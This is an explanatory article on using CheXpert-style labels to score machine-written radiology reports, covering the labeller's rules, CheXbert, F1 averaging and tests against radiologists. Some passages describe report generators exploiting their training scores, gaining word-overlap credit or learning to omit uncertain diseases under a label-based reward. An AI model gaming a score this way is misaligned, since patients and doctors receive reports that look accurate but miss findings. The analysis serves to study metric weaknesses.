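# CheXpert-style labelling as an automatic accuracy score for radiology reports, and the limits of its fixed label set for other clinical text

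## Radiology reports and the problem of scoring them automatically

CheXpert-style labelling measures how accurate a machine-written radiology report is. A program called a labeller reads a chest X-ray report and fills in a fixed form with 14 entries, called observations. Twelve are pathologies, such as pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The other two are "Support Devices", which covers tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The program labels each observation as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Developers run it on both the report their system wrote (the candidate report) and the radiologist's report of the same X-ray (the reference report). The score is the agreement between the two sets of labels.

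Irvin and colleagues at Stanford University published the CheXpert labeller in 2019 to label a large collection of X-rays. Two groups used it to score text within the same year. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a system that writes reports from images, and *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a system that condenses a radiologist's notes into a conclusion. Both groups were responding to a weakness in the usual scores, which counted shared words even though one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a radiology report.

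### What a report contains

A radiology report goes from the doctor who read the image to the doctor who requested it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format: details of the patient and the examination, relevant clinical information, a body that includes the findings, and an impression. The findings section describes what the radiologist sees in the image. The impression gives the conclusion, with a specific diagnosis where possible and a suggestion for further tests where appropriate.

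Liu and colleagues print a typical radiology report. Nothing in the image is abnormal, so nearly every clause reports the absence of a problem. The findings section rules out consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), effusion and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), describes the outline of the heart as normal, and notes that earlier congestion of the lung's vessels has cleared. The one-line impression excludes pneumonia and congestion.

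The impression may also draw on the patient's history and the referring doctor's question. A system given only the image may then be unable to reproduce it, so *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores only the findings section.

Denials are so common because the referring doctor usually wants something ruled out. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) words one such denial as "there is no evidence of pneumothorax". Radiologists also use stock phrases, and Liu and colleagues point out that a good portion of chest X-ray reports repeat the same few denials. Denials are also common outside chest imaging. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* examined 6,000 reports from X-ray, CT, MRI and other examinations and found that 15% of all words were in negative or speculative statements. Of the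 16,374 negations in sentence form, 95% opened with "no", "without", "not" or "none".

Two public collections appear throughout this literature. CheXpert, which shares its name with the labeller, contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Its 2019 release included labels but not the report texts. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 chest X-rays and their reports, from 227,827 examinations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

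Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the CheXpert labeller on the Boston reports, mostly on their impression sections. It marked pneumothorax as absent in 18.6% of examinations and present in 4.1%, so denials outnumbered affirmations by more than four to one. Pleural effusion showed the opposite pattern, with 23.3% marked present and 11.9% absent.

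### Why developers need an automatic score

The obvious way to grade a machine-written report is to ask a radiologist, but radiologists are short of time. Between 2003 and 2016, use of diagnostic imaging in the United States rose by 85% among Medicare enrolees and 66% among commercially insured adults, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026).

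Test sets run to thousands of reports. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 18,827 reports from Stanford and 29,494 from Rhode Island Hospital, but two radiologists compared its output with human summaries for only 50 of them. Even collections built to record expert judgement are small. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RadEvalX, which has 100 pairs of candidate and reference reports, and RadEvalExpert, which has 624.

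Training requires many more scores. In reinforcement learning, a system generates a text, receives a score as its reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring texts more likely. Zhang and colleagues scored two summaries for each training example, one sampled at random from the model and one built from its most probable words, and used the difference between the scores as the training signal. With 89,992 training examples from Stanford, a single pass through the data requires about 180,000 scores, more than any panel of radiologists could supply.

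### Why counting shared words fails

Developers first borrowed their scores from other kinds of text generation. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the candidate's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in the reference, and it marks down candidates that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, puts more weight on how much of the reference's wording the candidate recovers. Its most common variant here, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *k* words, the candidate *c* words and the reference *r* words, then

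ROUGE-L = 2*k* / (*c* + *r*).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "pneumonia is seen" and the candidate "pneumonia is not seen". All three words of the reference occur in order in the candidate, so the candidate's ROUGE-L score is 6/7, or 0.86, even though it means the opposite. The sentence "there is pneumonia" has the right meaning but shares only one word in sequence with the reference, so it scores 2/6, or 0.33.

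In their fuller example, the human-written summary of a report mentions a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and continuing effusions on both sides. One candidate summary opens with "no pneumothorax is observed" but repeats the clause on effusions word for word, and its ROUGE-L is 0.77. Another gets both facts right in slightly longer phrasing, and its ROUGE-L is 0.44. (A plain count of the words as printed gives about 0.80 and 0.63, a narrower gap in the same direction.) A developer choosing between them by ROUGE-L would pick the summary that misses the pneumothorax.

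The fault lies in how these scores are designed. *RadSight (2026)* notes that they treat all words equally, so "no" counts as much as "the". "Cardiomegaly" also does not count as a match for "heart enlargement", though the two mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues add that a negating word can be too far from the disease it negates for a four-word window to include both.

Yang and colleagues tested how often automatic scores rank a rewrite that keeps a statement's meaning above one that reverses it. They used 599 statements from radiology reports, each with one rewrite of each kind. ROUGE-L gave the correct rewrite a higher score in 47% of cases and BLEU-4 in 49%, with ties counted as failures. BLEU-1, the best of the word-overlap scores, did so in 56%.

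In a second test, Yang and colleagues wrote five versions of each of 2,448 whole reports, from a harmless rewording to a complete reversal. The fourth version turned every abnormal statement into a normal one, and the fifth also turned every normal statement into an abnormal one. The fifth is worse, but BLEU-1 scored it higher than the fourth in 65% of cases, because its inverted normal statements put disease words back into the text. These edits are artificial, and Yang and colleagues used them to promote their own score. Still, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Beyond Fluency* that a fluent spinal MRI report can score highly on the standard measures and still contain serious diagnostic errors, such as a finding assigned to the wrong level of the spine.

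A system trained on a word-overlap score can learn to exploit it. Liu and colleagues observe that if the reference report reads "no pleural effusion", "mild pleural effusion" scores higher than an empty line. They also trained a language model to generate reports without seeing any images. On MIMIC-CXR it reached a ROUGE score of 0.272, against 0.307 for the best system that used the X-ray, because most of the wording in a chest report is predictable without seeing the image.

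### Comparing facts instead of words

The alternative is to extract the facts from both texts and compare those. Zhang and colleagues write the facts of a text as a list of *m* variables, one for each condition of interest, and define the factual accuracy of a candidate as the share of variables on which it matches the reference:

*s* = (number of matching variables) / *m*.

In the pneumothorax example, the two variables are pneumothorax and effusion, and the human summary reports both as present. The candidate that denies pneumothorax matches only on effusion and scores 1/2, while the reworded candidate matches on both and scores 1, so the score now ranks them correctly. Omitting a disease and inventing one lower the score equally, so a candidate must avoid both errors to score well.

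For this to work the extraction has to capture assertion status as well as the name of the condition:

- A condition is *present* when the text affirms it, as in "a large pleural effusion".
- It is *absent* when the text denies it, as in "no pneumothorax".
- It is *uncertain* when the text leaves the matter open, as in a remark that infection "cannot be excluded".

*CLEAR (2025)* notes that radiologists often leave negative findings unstated, so a report that never mentions a fracture and one that says there is none may describe the same patient. A score's designers must decide whether to treat the two reports as equal.

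### Precision, recall, F1 and averaging

The share of matching variables works for a single text but misleads over a whole test set, because most conditions are rare. Liu and colleagues calculated that a system declaring every patient free of disease would have an accuracy, averaged over the labels, of 0.828 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.911 on Open-I, a smaller public collection from Indiana. Their own system, when trained for word overlap alone, reached 0.834 on MIMIC-CXR, only 0.006 higher.

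Researchers therefore prefer measures that ignore the easy cases where both reports agree that a finding is absent. Suppose that 10 of 100 reference reports describe a pneumothorax as present, and that 8 of the corresponding candidate reports do, 6 of them correctly. That gives 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives (the cases the candidates missed).

*Precision* is the share of the candidates' positive claims that are correct: 6/8, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the positives in the references that the candidates caught: 6/10, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

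F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 12/18 = 0.67.

The system that declares everyone healthy has no true positives, and its F1 is 0.

Each observation has its own F1 value, and these values need to be combined. The invented counts below add a common condition and a rare one to the same 100 reports.

| Observation | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
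| Fracture | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Macro average | | | | 0.63 |
| Micro average | 52 | 8 | 12 | 0.84 |

The *macro average* is the plain mean of the three F1 values, so fracture counts as much as effusion even though it has only a handful of cases. The *micro average* pools the counts first and computes one F1 from the totals, so the common condition dominates. Both are valid, but a macro figure from one publication is not comparable with a micro figure from another. The two can differ widely in practice. Liu and colleagues reported a macro precision of 0.313 and a micro precision of 0.634 for the same system, and they warn that macro figures can be noisy because the value for a rare class may depend on just a few examples.

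Another option is to compute F1 for each report and average the results, as *ViBMR (2026)* does for brain scans. If the reference lists effusion and pneumonia and the candidate lists effusion and fracture, the candidate has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 0.5.

### Kendall's tau

An automatic score is useful only if it agrees with the radiologists whose judgement it replaces. The usual way to check is to have radiologists count the errors in a set of reports, then compare the ranking by error count with the ranking by score. *Kendall's tau* measures how well the two rankings agree, from -1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It is the number of pairs of reports that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if radiologists rank four reports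 A, B, C, D from best to worst and the score ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties.

Huang and colleagues calculated tau-b between several scores and radiologists' total error counts, with the sign set so that higher means better agreement. On RadEvalX, tau-b was 0.262 for ROUGE-L and 0.142 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.262 means that the score ranks about 63 of every 100 pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists, compared with 50 expected by chance. On the larger RadEvalExpert, the values fell to 0.040 and -0.021, which is almost no agreement. BERTScore, which replaces exact word matches with a neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning, had lower values than ROUGE-L on both sets, at 0.107 and 0.034.

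Huang and colleagues also tried a baseline that adds up the findings in the two reports without comparing them. Longer reports have more room for error, and this count scored 0.288 on RadEvalX and 0.261 on RadEvalExpert, higher than BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore on both.

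## How the labeller reads a report and how its labels become a score

The CheXpert labeller assigns its 14 labels by hand-written rules. Researchers then score a candidate report by comparing its labels with those of the reference report, but they use several methods of comparison, which can give widely different results for the same reports.

### The 14 observations

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) chose the observations in *CheXpert* after a board-certified radiologist reviewed 1,000 Stanford reports to see what a program could feasibly extract. They picked categories that were common in the reports and clinically relevant, and where possible they took their terms from the glossary of the Fleischner Society, a medical society for chest radiology. They included pneumonia for images that suggested infection as the main diagnosis, although doctors also use symptoms and tests to diagnose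 it.

The table shows how often the labeller marked each observation as present or uncertain, as a share of the 187,641 examinations in the CheXpert training set.

| Observation | Meaning | Present | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | None of the pathologies below | 8.9% | – |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widened outline of the heart and central chest | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12.3% | 3.5% |
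| Lung Lesion | Nodule or mass in the lung | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Lung Opacity | Any area of lung that looks whiter than it should | 49.4% | 2.3% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue, often from heart failure | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Pneumonia | Lung infection | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Atelectasis | Partly collapsed lung | 15.6% | 15.7% |
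| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Pleural Effusion | Fluid between the lung and the chest wall | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Pleural Other | Other changes in the lining of the lung, such as thickening | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Fracture | Broken bone | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers | 56.4% | 0.5% |

In *NegBio*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017) at the US National Institutes of Health also used 14 categories, but for a different set of reports. Only seven of the categories appear under the same name in the Stanford list. The NIH list included emphysema, fibrosis and hernia, but had no entry for fractures or devices.

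The Stanford categories also overlap. Consolidation, for example, is one kind of lung opacity, so a report describing a single patch on the image can receive one label or two, depending on the radiologist's wording.

### How a phrase becomes a label

The labeller works in three stages. In the first, *mention extraction*, it searches the report for phrases from a long list and treats each match as a mention. Several radiologists compiled the list to cover the different ways of naming each observation. Johnson and colleagues note that, for pneumothorax, it also covers the plural "pneumothoraces" and the abbreviation "ptx".

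Irvin and colleagues designed the labeller for the impression section of a report. Zhang and colleagues found it less accurate on findings sections, where radiologists write in a different style. They therefore gave no label score to two systems that build summaries by copying sentences from the findings.

In *mention classification*, the labeller assigns an assertion status to each mention. It first tries some of the uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. A mention that matches none of them counts as present. "Uncertain" can mean that the radiologist is in doubt, as in "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema". It can also mean that the wording is ambiguous, as in "heart size is stable", which leaves open whether the heart was enlarged to begin with, even though the radiologist may be quite sure.

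The phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax" shows why some uncertainty rules have to come before negation. One negation rule matches the word "exclude" followed by an observation. If the labeller applied that rule first, it would mark pneumothorax as absent, although the radiologist meant that it might be present. Irvin and colleagues therefore put a rule for "cannot exclude" in the first group, which runs before the negation rules, so the labeller marks the mention as uncertain.

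In *mention aggregation*, the labeller combines all mentions of an observation into one label:

- If at least one mention is present, the label is present.
- Otherwise, if at least one mention is uncertain, the label is uncertain.
- Otherwise, if at least one mention is absent, the label is absent.
- If there are no mentions, the label is "not mentioned".

A report that reads "No pneumothorax on the left. Small pneumothorax on the right" therefore gets the label "present" for pneumothorax. The label omits the side, the size, and any comparison with an earlier image.

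### From NegEx to CheXpert

The classification rules derive from NegEx, a widely used program that looks for negating words near the name of a disease. NegEx matches strings of characters without analysing the sentence's grammar. In early versions, a negating word applied only to a fixed number of words after it. Peng and colleagues give the example "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where NegEx missed the negation of "effusion" because the word comes more than five words after "clear".

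Later versions of NegEx extended a negation's reach to the end of the sentence, which caused the opposite error. When a note described a patient as "not terribly cooperative" and difficult to keep focused, NegEx applied the "not" to both descriptions and recorded the difficulty focusing as absent.

NegBio, the program by Peng and colleagues, uses grammar to determine how far a negation reaches. A parser turns the sentence into a graph in which words are points and grammatical relations are arrows. The program then compares the arrows around the word for the finding with a set of patterns. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", an arrow marked "of" links "clear" directly to "effusion", however many words separate them, and that link matches a pattern for negation.

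Peng and colleagues measured how much negation detection helps on Open-I reports. When a program listed every finding it could locate and ignored negation, only 13.8% of the findings it reported as present really were. Adding NegEx raised that to 77.2%, and NegBio raised it to 89.8%.

They also reported that the parser often failed on the long, verbless phrases that radiologists like to write. The rules missed double negatives such as "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions", which the team called an open challenge. In their view, the correct reading of such a sentence was that the effusion was present, whereas Irvin and colleagues later classed it as uncertain.

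The CheXpert labeller kept the grammatical graph but replaced a general-purpose medical dictionary tool, which had worked poorly on the Stanford reports, with the radiologists' phrase list. It also added rules for more ways of expressing denial and doubt, and split the uncertainty rules into the two groups described above.

The rules still cover only the wordings that their writers thought of. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the labeller handled "cannot exclude" but missed the uncertainty in "cannot be entirely excluded", because no rule matched it. The labeller also marked a fracture as present when the text said "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture".

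### CheXbert

To overcome this, Smit and colleagues built CheXbert, a version of BERT that labels reports without hand-written rules. BERT is a neural network that learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before being trained for a particular task. It splits a report into tokens (words and pieces of words) and adds a special token at the start. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates these lists with information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the special token's list of 768 numbers serves as a summary of the whole report.

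Fourteen small output units, called heads, take that summary as input. Thirteen of them output present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The fourteenth, for "No Finding", outputs only present or blank. Together the heads have about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 110 million in the rest of the network. The network accepts at most 512 tokens, and only 3 of the 190,460 Stanford impressions were longer.

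The developers trained CheXbert in several steps:

1. They started from BlueBERT, a BERT that other researchers had already trained on abstracts of medical papers and on clinical notes.
2. They trained it to reproduce the labels that the rule-based CheXpert labeller had given to the Stanford impressions.
3. They trained it further on a set of 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, holding back a quarter of them to monitor progress.
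4. For this last step they doubled the hand-labelled set by machine-translating each report into German and back, which produces a paraphrase with the same labels.

A physician checked 100 of the translations and found that 60 fully kept the meaning, 26 contained minor errors and 14 changed or lost something major. A network that learned only from the hand-labelled reports reached an F1 of 0.705, one that learned only from the rules reached 0.755, and one that learned from both reached 0.775. Despite their errors, the translations helped, and using them together with BlueBERT raised the F1 to 0.798.

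CheXbert correctly labels some phrases that no rule covered. It recognises a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, and it marks cardiomegaly as absent when the heart is "slightly larger but still within normal range". It is also faster. On one processor core, the rules took 36 hours to label the 190,460 impressions and CheXbert took 3.7 hours. On a graphics card, CheXbert took about 18 minutes. This speed matters because a single pass of reinforcement learning can require about 190,000 scores.

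CheXbert has wider coverage than the CheXpert rules, but its labels are harder to check. Anyone who doubts a label from the rules can look up the phrase and the rule that produced it, whereas CheXbert outputs only the label. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which still compares against CheXpert, NegBio and CheXbert, describes a labeller that also returns the passage behind each label. One of the paper's measures gives credit only when the label is right and the passage is relevant and appears in the report.

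### What "No Finding" leaves out

The labeller derives "No Finding" from its other labels, not from phrases such as "normal chest". It marks "No Finding" as present if none of the 12 pathologies is present or uncertain. Irvin and colleagues intended the label to capture the absence of all pathologies, but the rule covers only those 12.

Suppose a reference report describes only a large hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach has moved up into the chest. A hernia is not among the 12 pathologies, so by the published rule the report counts as "No Finding". A candidate report that calls the chest normal gets the same label, so the two agree on all 14 observations even though the candidate missed the only abnormality. "Support Devices" is not a pathology either, so a report about a misplaced feeding tube can also be labelled "No Finding".

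Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 Boston reports by hand. Only 38% of the reports that the labeller marked "No Finding" had that label from the radiologist. The radiologist gave it to 30 reports. The labeller gave it to 26 of those, and the percentages imply that it also gave it to about 42 others. The sample deliberately included many abnormal reports, which makes the 38% figure lower than it would be in routine practice. The team did not break the errors down, so abnormalities outside the labeller's list may account for only some of them.

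CheXbert may behave differently, because its "No Finding" head uses the report text directly and does not depend on the other 13. Smit and colleagues point out that CheXbert can leave "No Finding" blank when every other entry is blank too, which hints at an abnormality outside the list. They did not test how well it recognises such conditions. Most of the head's training labels came from the rule, so it could easily have learned to miss the conditions the rule misses.

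Because "No Finding" is derived from the other labels, one error can count twice in the score. If the reference report is normal and the candidate report includes a false pleural effusion, the candidate's labels for both "Pleural Effusion" and "No Finding" are wrong. The same error counts only once when the reference already contains another pathology.

### Turning labels into a number

The first step in most label scores is to reduce the four possible labels to two. "Present" becomes 1, while "absent" and "not mentioned" both become 0. "Uncertain" becomes 1 or 0, depending on the researcher.

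Merging "absent" with "not mentioned" discards a lot of information, because a report that denies a finding then gets the same label as one that never mentions it. In the Stanford impressions, the labeller found a denial of pneumothorax in 25% of reports and no mention of it in 64%, according to the counts Smit and colleagues report.

The simplest score is the share of matching labels, which Zhang and colleagues used as a training reward. They dropped any of the 14 observations that were present in fewer than 3% of their validation reports, because the F1 for such rare observations varied widely when they retrained the same model from a different random starting point. They also dropped "Pleural Other" and "Support Devices" as too ambiguous, which left nine observations for Stanford and eight for Rhode Island.

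In one of their examples, the human summary mentions edema, effusions on both sides, and opacities that may be infection or atelectasis. The baseline system wrote only that there was no significant change, and scored 0.33. That score is consistent with three matches out of nine, on cardiomegaly, consolidation and pneumothorax, which neither summary mentions. The radiologist's findings section does mention cardiomegaly, so both summaries left out a real abnormality and the score counted that as agreement.

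Over a whole test set, most of the credit comes from observations that neither report mentions. The labeller marked a fracture as present in 1.7% of the Boston examinations, so a system that never mentions fractures agrees with the reference about 98% of the time on that observation. Liu and colleagues compared seven systems on Boston data. Six had zero precision on fractures, yet each of those six systems' accuracy, averaged over all observations, was between 0.834 and 0.868.

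F1 gives no credit for shared silence. Researchers usually compute it over the whole test set and report the macro or the micro average:

Macro F1-14 = (F1 for observation 1 + ... + F1 for observation 14) / 14

Micro F1-14 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where Σ adds up the counts for all 14 observations.

Many papers also report both averages over only five observations: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Irvin and colleagues chose these five, for their clinical significance and frequency, as the tasks in a competition for X-ray image classifiers. The shorter list avoids the noisiest categories, but it also leaves out pneumothorax, pneumonia and fracture, so errors on those don't affect a system's F1-5.

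A different kind of score skips the labels. It takes the 768-number summary that CheXbert computes for each report, before the 14 heads read it, and measures the angle between the two lists. If *u* is the list for the candidate and *v* the list for the reference, the *embedding similarity* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This score can register differences between two reports that have identical labels. Nobody can read off which difference moved it, though, and CheXbert's training gave the summary no reason to keep details that do not help with the 14 labels.

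Each of these scores is called "CheXbert" in at least one paper, and some have other names too. In *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025) used CheXbert to produce the labels and called the result "CheXpert F1". They reported four values for one system on one test set: 0.219 for macro F1-14, 0.323 for micro F1-14, 0.335 for macro F1-5 and 0.374 for micro F1-5. The highest is 1.7 times the lowest, so a reader who saw only a CheXbert score of 0.35 in another paper could not tell whether that system was better or worse.

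Smit and colleagues' score of 0.798 measures how well CheXbert's labels match a radiologist's labels for the same report, not the quality of any machine-written report. It averages separate F1 values for present, absent and uncertain, weighting each by how often it occurs.

### Uncertainty, averaging and severity

A label score gives different weights to different errors, partly through choices that papers seldom discuss, such as how to count an "uncertain" label. Irvin and colleagues had to make this choice when they trained image classifiers on the labels, and they tried five approaches. The two simplest were U-Zeros, which treats every uncertain label as absent, and U-Ones, which treats it as present.

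Neither approach was better for every finding. The team measured each classifier by the area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. U-Ones scored higher for atelectasis (0.858, against 0.811 for U-Zeros), but U-Zeros scored higher for consolidation (0.932, against 0.899 for U-Ones). These results are for images, but they suggest that a radiologist's "possible atelectasis" and "possible consolidation" indicate different probabilities of disease.

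When the labels are used to score text, the choice changes which reports count as positive. The labeller marked pneumonia as present in 2.4% of the Stanford examinations and uncertain in 8.3%, so U-Ones gives more than four times as many positive reference reports for pneumonia as U-Zeros. If the reference reads "pneumonia cannot be excluded" and the candidate reads "no pneumonia", the pair is a match under U-Zeros but a missed case of pneumonia under U-Ones.

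Zhang and colleagues merged "uncertain" with "present" for simplicity. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues refer only to standard protocols from the literature, so it is unclear how they treated "uncertain". *ChestPheNoT* avoids the problem by reporting one F1 for present findings only and another averaged over present, absent and uncertain as separate classes.

The method of averaging also weights the observations. A macro average gives "Pleural Other", present in 1.3% of examinations, the same weight as "Pleural Effusion", present in 40%. Common observations dominate a micro average. "Support Devices", which covers items such as tubes and pacemakers, makes up 23% of all the "present" labels in the Stanford training set, and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) makes up just under 4%. A system tested on reports with those proportions could raise its micro average more by reliably mentioning support devices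 than by finding every pneumothorax.

Neither average accounts for clinical severity. A large pneumothorax can kill a patient within hours, while leaving a pacemaker out of the report is usually harmless, but a missed label counts the same in both cases. A trace of fluid and a chest half full of it are also both labelled "present". Researchers who want the score to reflect severity need information from outside the 14 labels.

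### A reward built from the labels

Liu and colleagues tried to handle uncertainty more carefully when they turned the labels into a reward for reinforcement learning. They needed reinforcement learning because ordinary training relies on a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in the network would change the score, and the labeller's yes-or-no rules don't provide one. McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Chexpert++*, later trained a neural network to imitate the rules, partly to remove this obstacle, and its labels matched those from the rules 99.81% of the time.

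The reward treats each label as evidence about whether the patient has the disease. Let *a* be the probability of disease given the candidate's label, and *b* the probability given the reference's label. For one observation, the reward is the probability that the two reports agree about the patient, if each is treated as an independent draw:

*r* = *ab* + (1 - *a*)(1 - *b*).

The first term is the chance that both point to disease and the second the chance that both point to none. The total reward is the sum over the observations. Liu and colleagues then fixed the probabilities by assumption. They trusted the labeller's "present" and set its probability to 1. Because the diseases are rare, they set the probability to 0 for both "absent" and "not mentioned". They had no good estimate for "uncertain" and chose 0.5. Putting these values into the formula gives every possible reward:

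| Candidate's label | Reference: present | Reference: uncertain | Reference: absent or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent or not mentioned | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle row is constant because, with *a* = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5*b* + 0.5(1 - *b*), which is 0.5 for any *b*. A candidate that hedges on a disease therefore earns 0.5 whatever the reference contains. The middle column is constant for the same reason, so when the radiologist was uncertain, a candidate earns 0.5 whether it conveys that uncertainty, asserts the disease or denies it.

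The bottom row combines "absent" and "not mentioned", so a system loses no reward for leaving out a denial. It can drop "no pneumothorax" from every report, even if the referring doctor asked for the X-ray to rule one out.

The table also gives the average score for each strategy when the reference is not itself uncertain. If *q* is the chance that the reference marks a disease as present, asserting the disease scores *q* on average, hedging scores 0.5, and denying or omitting it scores 1 - *q*. Denying or omitting the disease therefore scores highest whenever *q* is below one half. If the image suggests a 30% chance of pneumonia, omitting it scores 0.7, hedging 0.5 and asserting it 0.3, although a careful radiologist would probably mention the possibility. Liu and colleagues attribute their system's low recall to the reward they trained it with.

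### A worked example

Irvin and colleagues print a report with the labeller's output, which can serve as the reference. The radiologist describes the outline of the heart and central chest as unremarkable. The lungs show a diffuse reticular (net-like) pattern, which could come from an atypical infection or chronic scarring. There is no focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. The last line notes mild degenerative changes in the lower spine and "old right rib fractures".

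The labeller marks "Lung Opacity" as present because of the reticular pattern, and "Fracture" as present because of the fractures. It marks "Pneumonia" as uncertain because "infection" is on its phrase list for pneumonia and the word "or" makes that mention uncertain. It marks enlarged cardiomediastinum, consolidation, pneumothorax and pleural effusion as absent, and leaves the other seven observations, including "No Finding", blank. It doesn't record the degenerative changes in the spine because no observation covers them.

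A candidate report could be identical to the reference except for its last line, which reads "acute fracture of the left clavicle". The side, bone and age of the fracture are all wrong. The old rib fractures probably needed no treatment, whereas a doctor who believed the candidate would examine the patient for a new collarbone injury. But the labeller finds the word "fracture" with no denial or doubt attached and marks fracture as present, so all 14 labels match the reference.

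The table compares this candidate with four others. The F1 columns pool the "present" labels of this one report, and the reward is the sum of Liu and colleagues' formula over the 13 observations other than "No Finding". The highest possible reward here is 12.5 because the reference is uncertain about pneumonia.

| Candidate | Matches among 14 four-way labels | F1, uncertain as absent | F1, uncertain as present | Reward |
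|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| Acute left clavicle fracture in place of old right rib fractures | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| Fractures left out, the rest copied | 13 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 11.5 |
| All four denials left out, the rest copied | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| Possible infection turned into definite pneumonia, the rest copied | 13 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 12.5 |

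The candidate with the invented injury scores the same as the exact copy in every column. The candidate that leaves out the old fractures has the lowest F1 and the lowest reward, though its error is arguably the least harmful in the table. Changing a possible infection to a definite one does not lower the score in two of the four columns.

The five-observation F1 would not reflect any of these differences. None of its five observations is present in the reference or in any of the candidates, so this report adds no true positives, false positives or false negatives. CheXbert has no rules that can be applied by hand, and some of its labels for these texts could differ. But it fills in the same 14 entries, none of which records the side, bone or age of a fracture.

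## Tests against radiologists who labelled the same reports and images

Researchers test a labeller by having radiologists fill in the same 14 entries by hand. In most tests, the radiologists work from the same reports as the labeller, so the result measures how well it interprets text. In a few, they look at the X-rays instead, which tests whether labels taken from a report also describe the image. Labellers agree closely with radiologists who read the reports, at least on common observations, but much less with those who look at the images.

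### The original Stanford test

Irvin and colleagues tested the CheXpert labeller on 1,000 randomly sampled reports, each from a different patient. They had not used any reports from these patients to develop the labeller. Two board-certified radiologists drew up labelling conventions, labelled every report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The team scored three tasks. For mention extraction, any label other than "not mentioned" counted as a detection. For negation detection, only "absent" labels counted, and for uncertainty detection, only "uncertain" labels did. The macro F1 was 0.948 for mentions, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty.

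Results varied widely between observations, most of all for uncertainty, where F1 ranged from 0.936 for atelectasis to 0.286 for "Lung Opacity". Smit and colleagues later found a sentence in a Boston report that suggests one reason for the low figure. The radiologist described new opacities as "suspicious for aspiration" (inhaled food or fluid). Only the cause of the opacities was in doubt, but the labeller marked the opacities themselves as uncertain.

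None of the three tasks separately tests the "present" label, which most label scores depend on. If a report rules out a fracture but the labeller marks it as present, the mention task still counts that as a correct detection.

### The same labeller on Boston reports

Johnson and colleagues repeated the three tasks on their 687 hand-labelled Boston reports, which include an unusually large share of abnormal ones. The radiologist, who had eight years' experience, followed the Stanford guidelines. The table compares the CheXpert labeller's F1 at the two hospitals for ten of the observations. A dash means that F1 could not be calculated or the radiologist found no such cases.

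| Observation | Mention, Stanford | Mention, Boston | Absent, Stanford | Absent, Boston | Uncertain, Stanford | Uncertain, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Effusion | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.511 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.167 |
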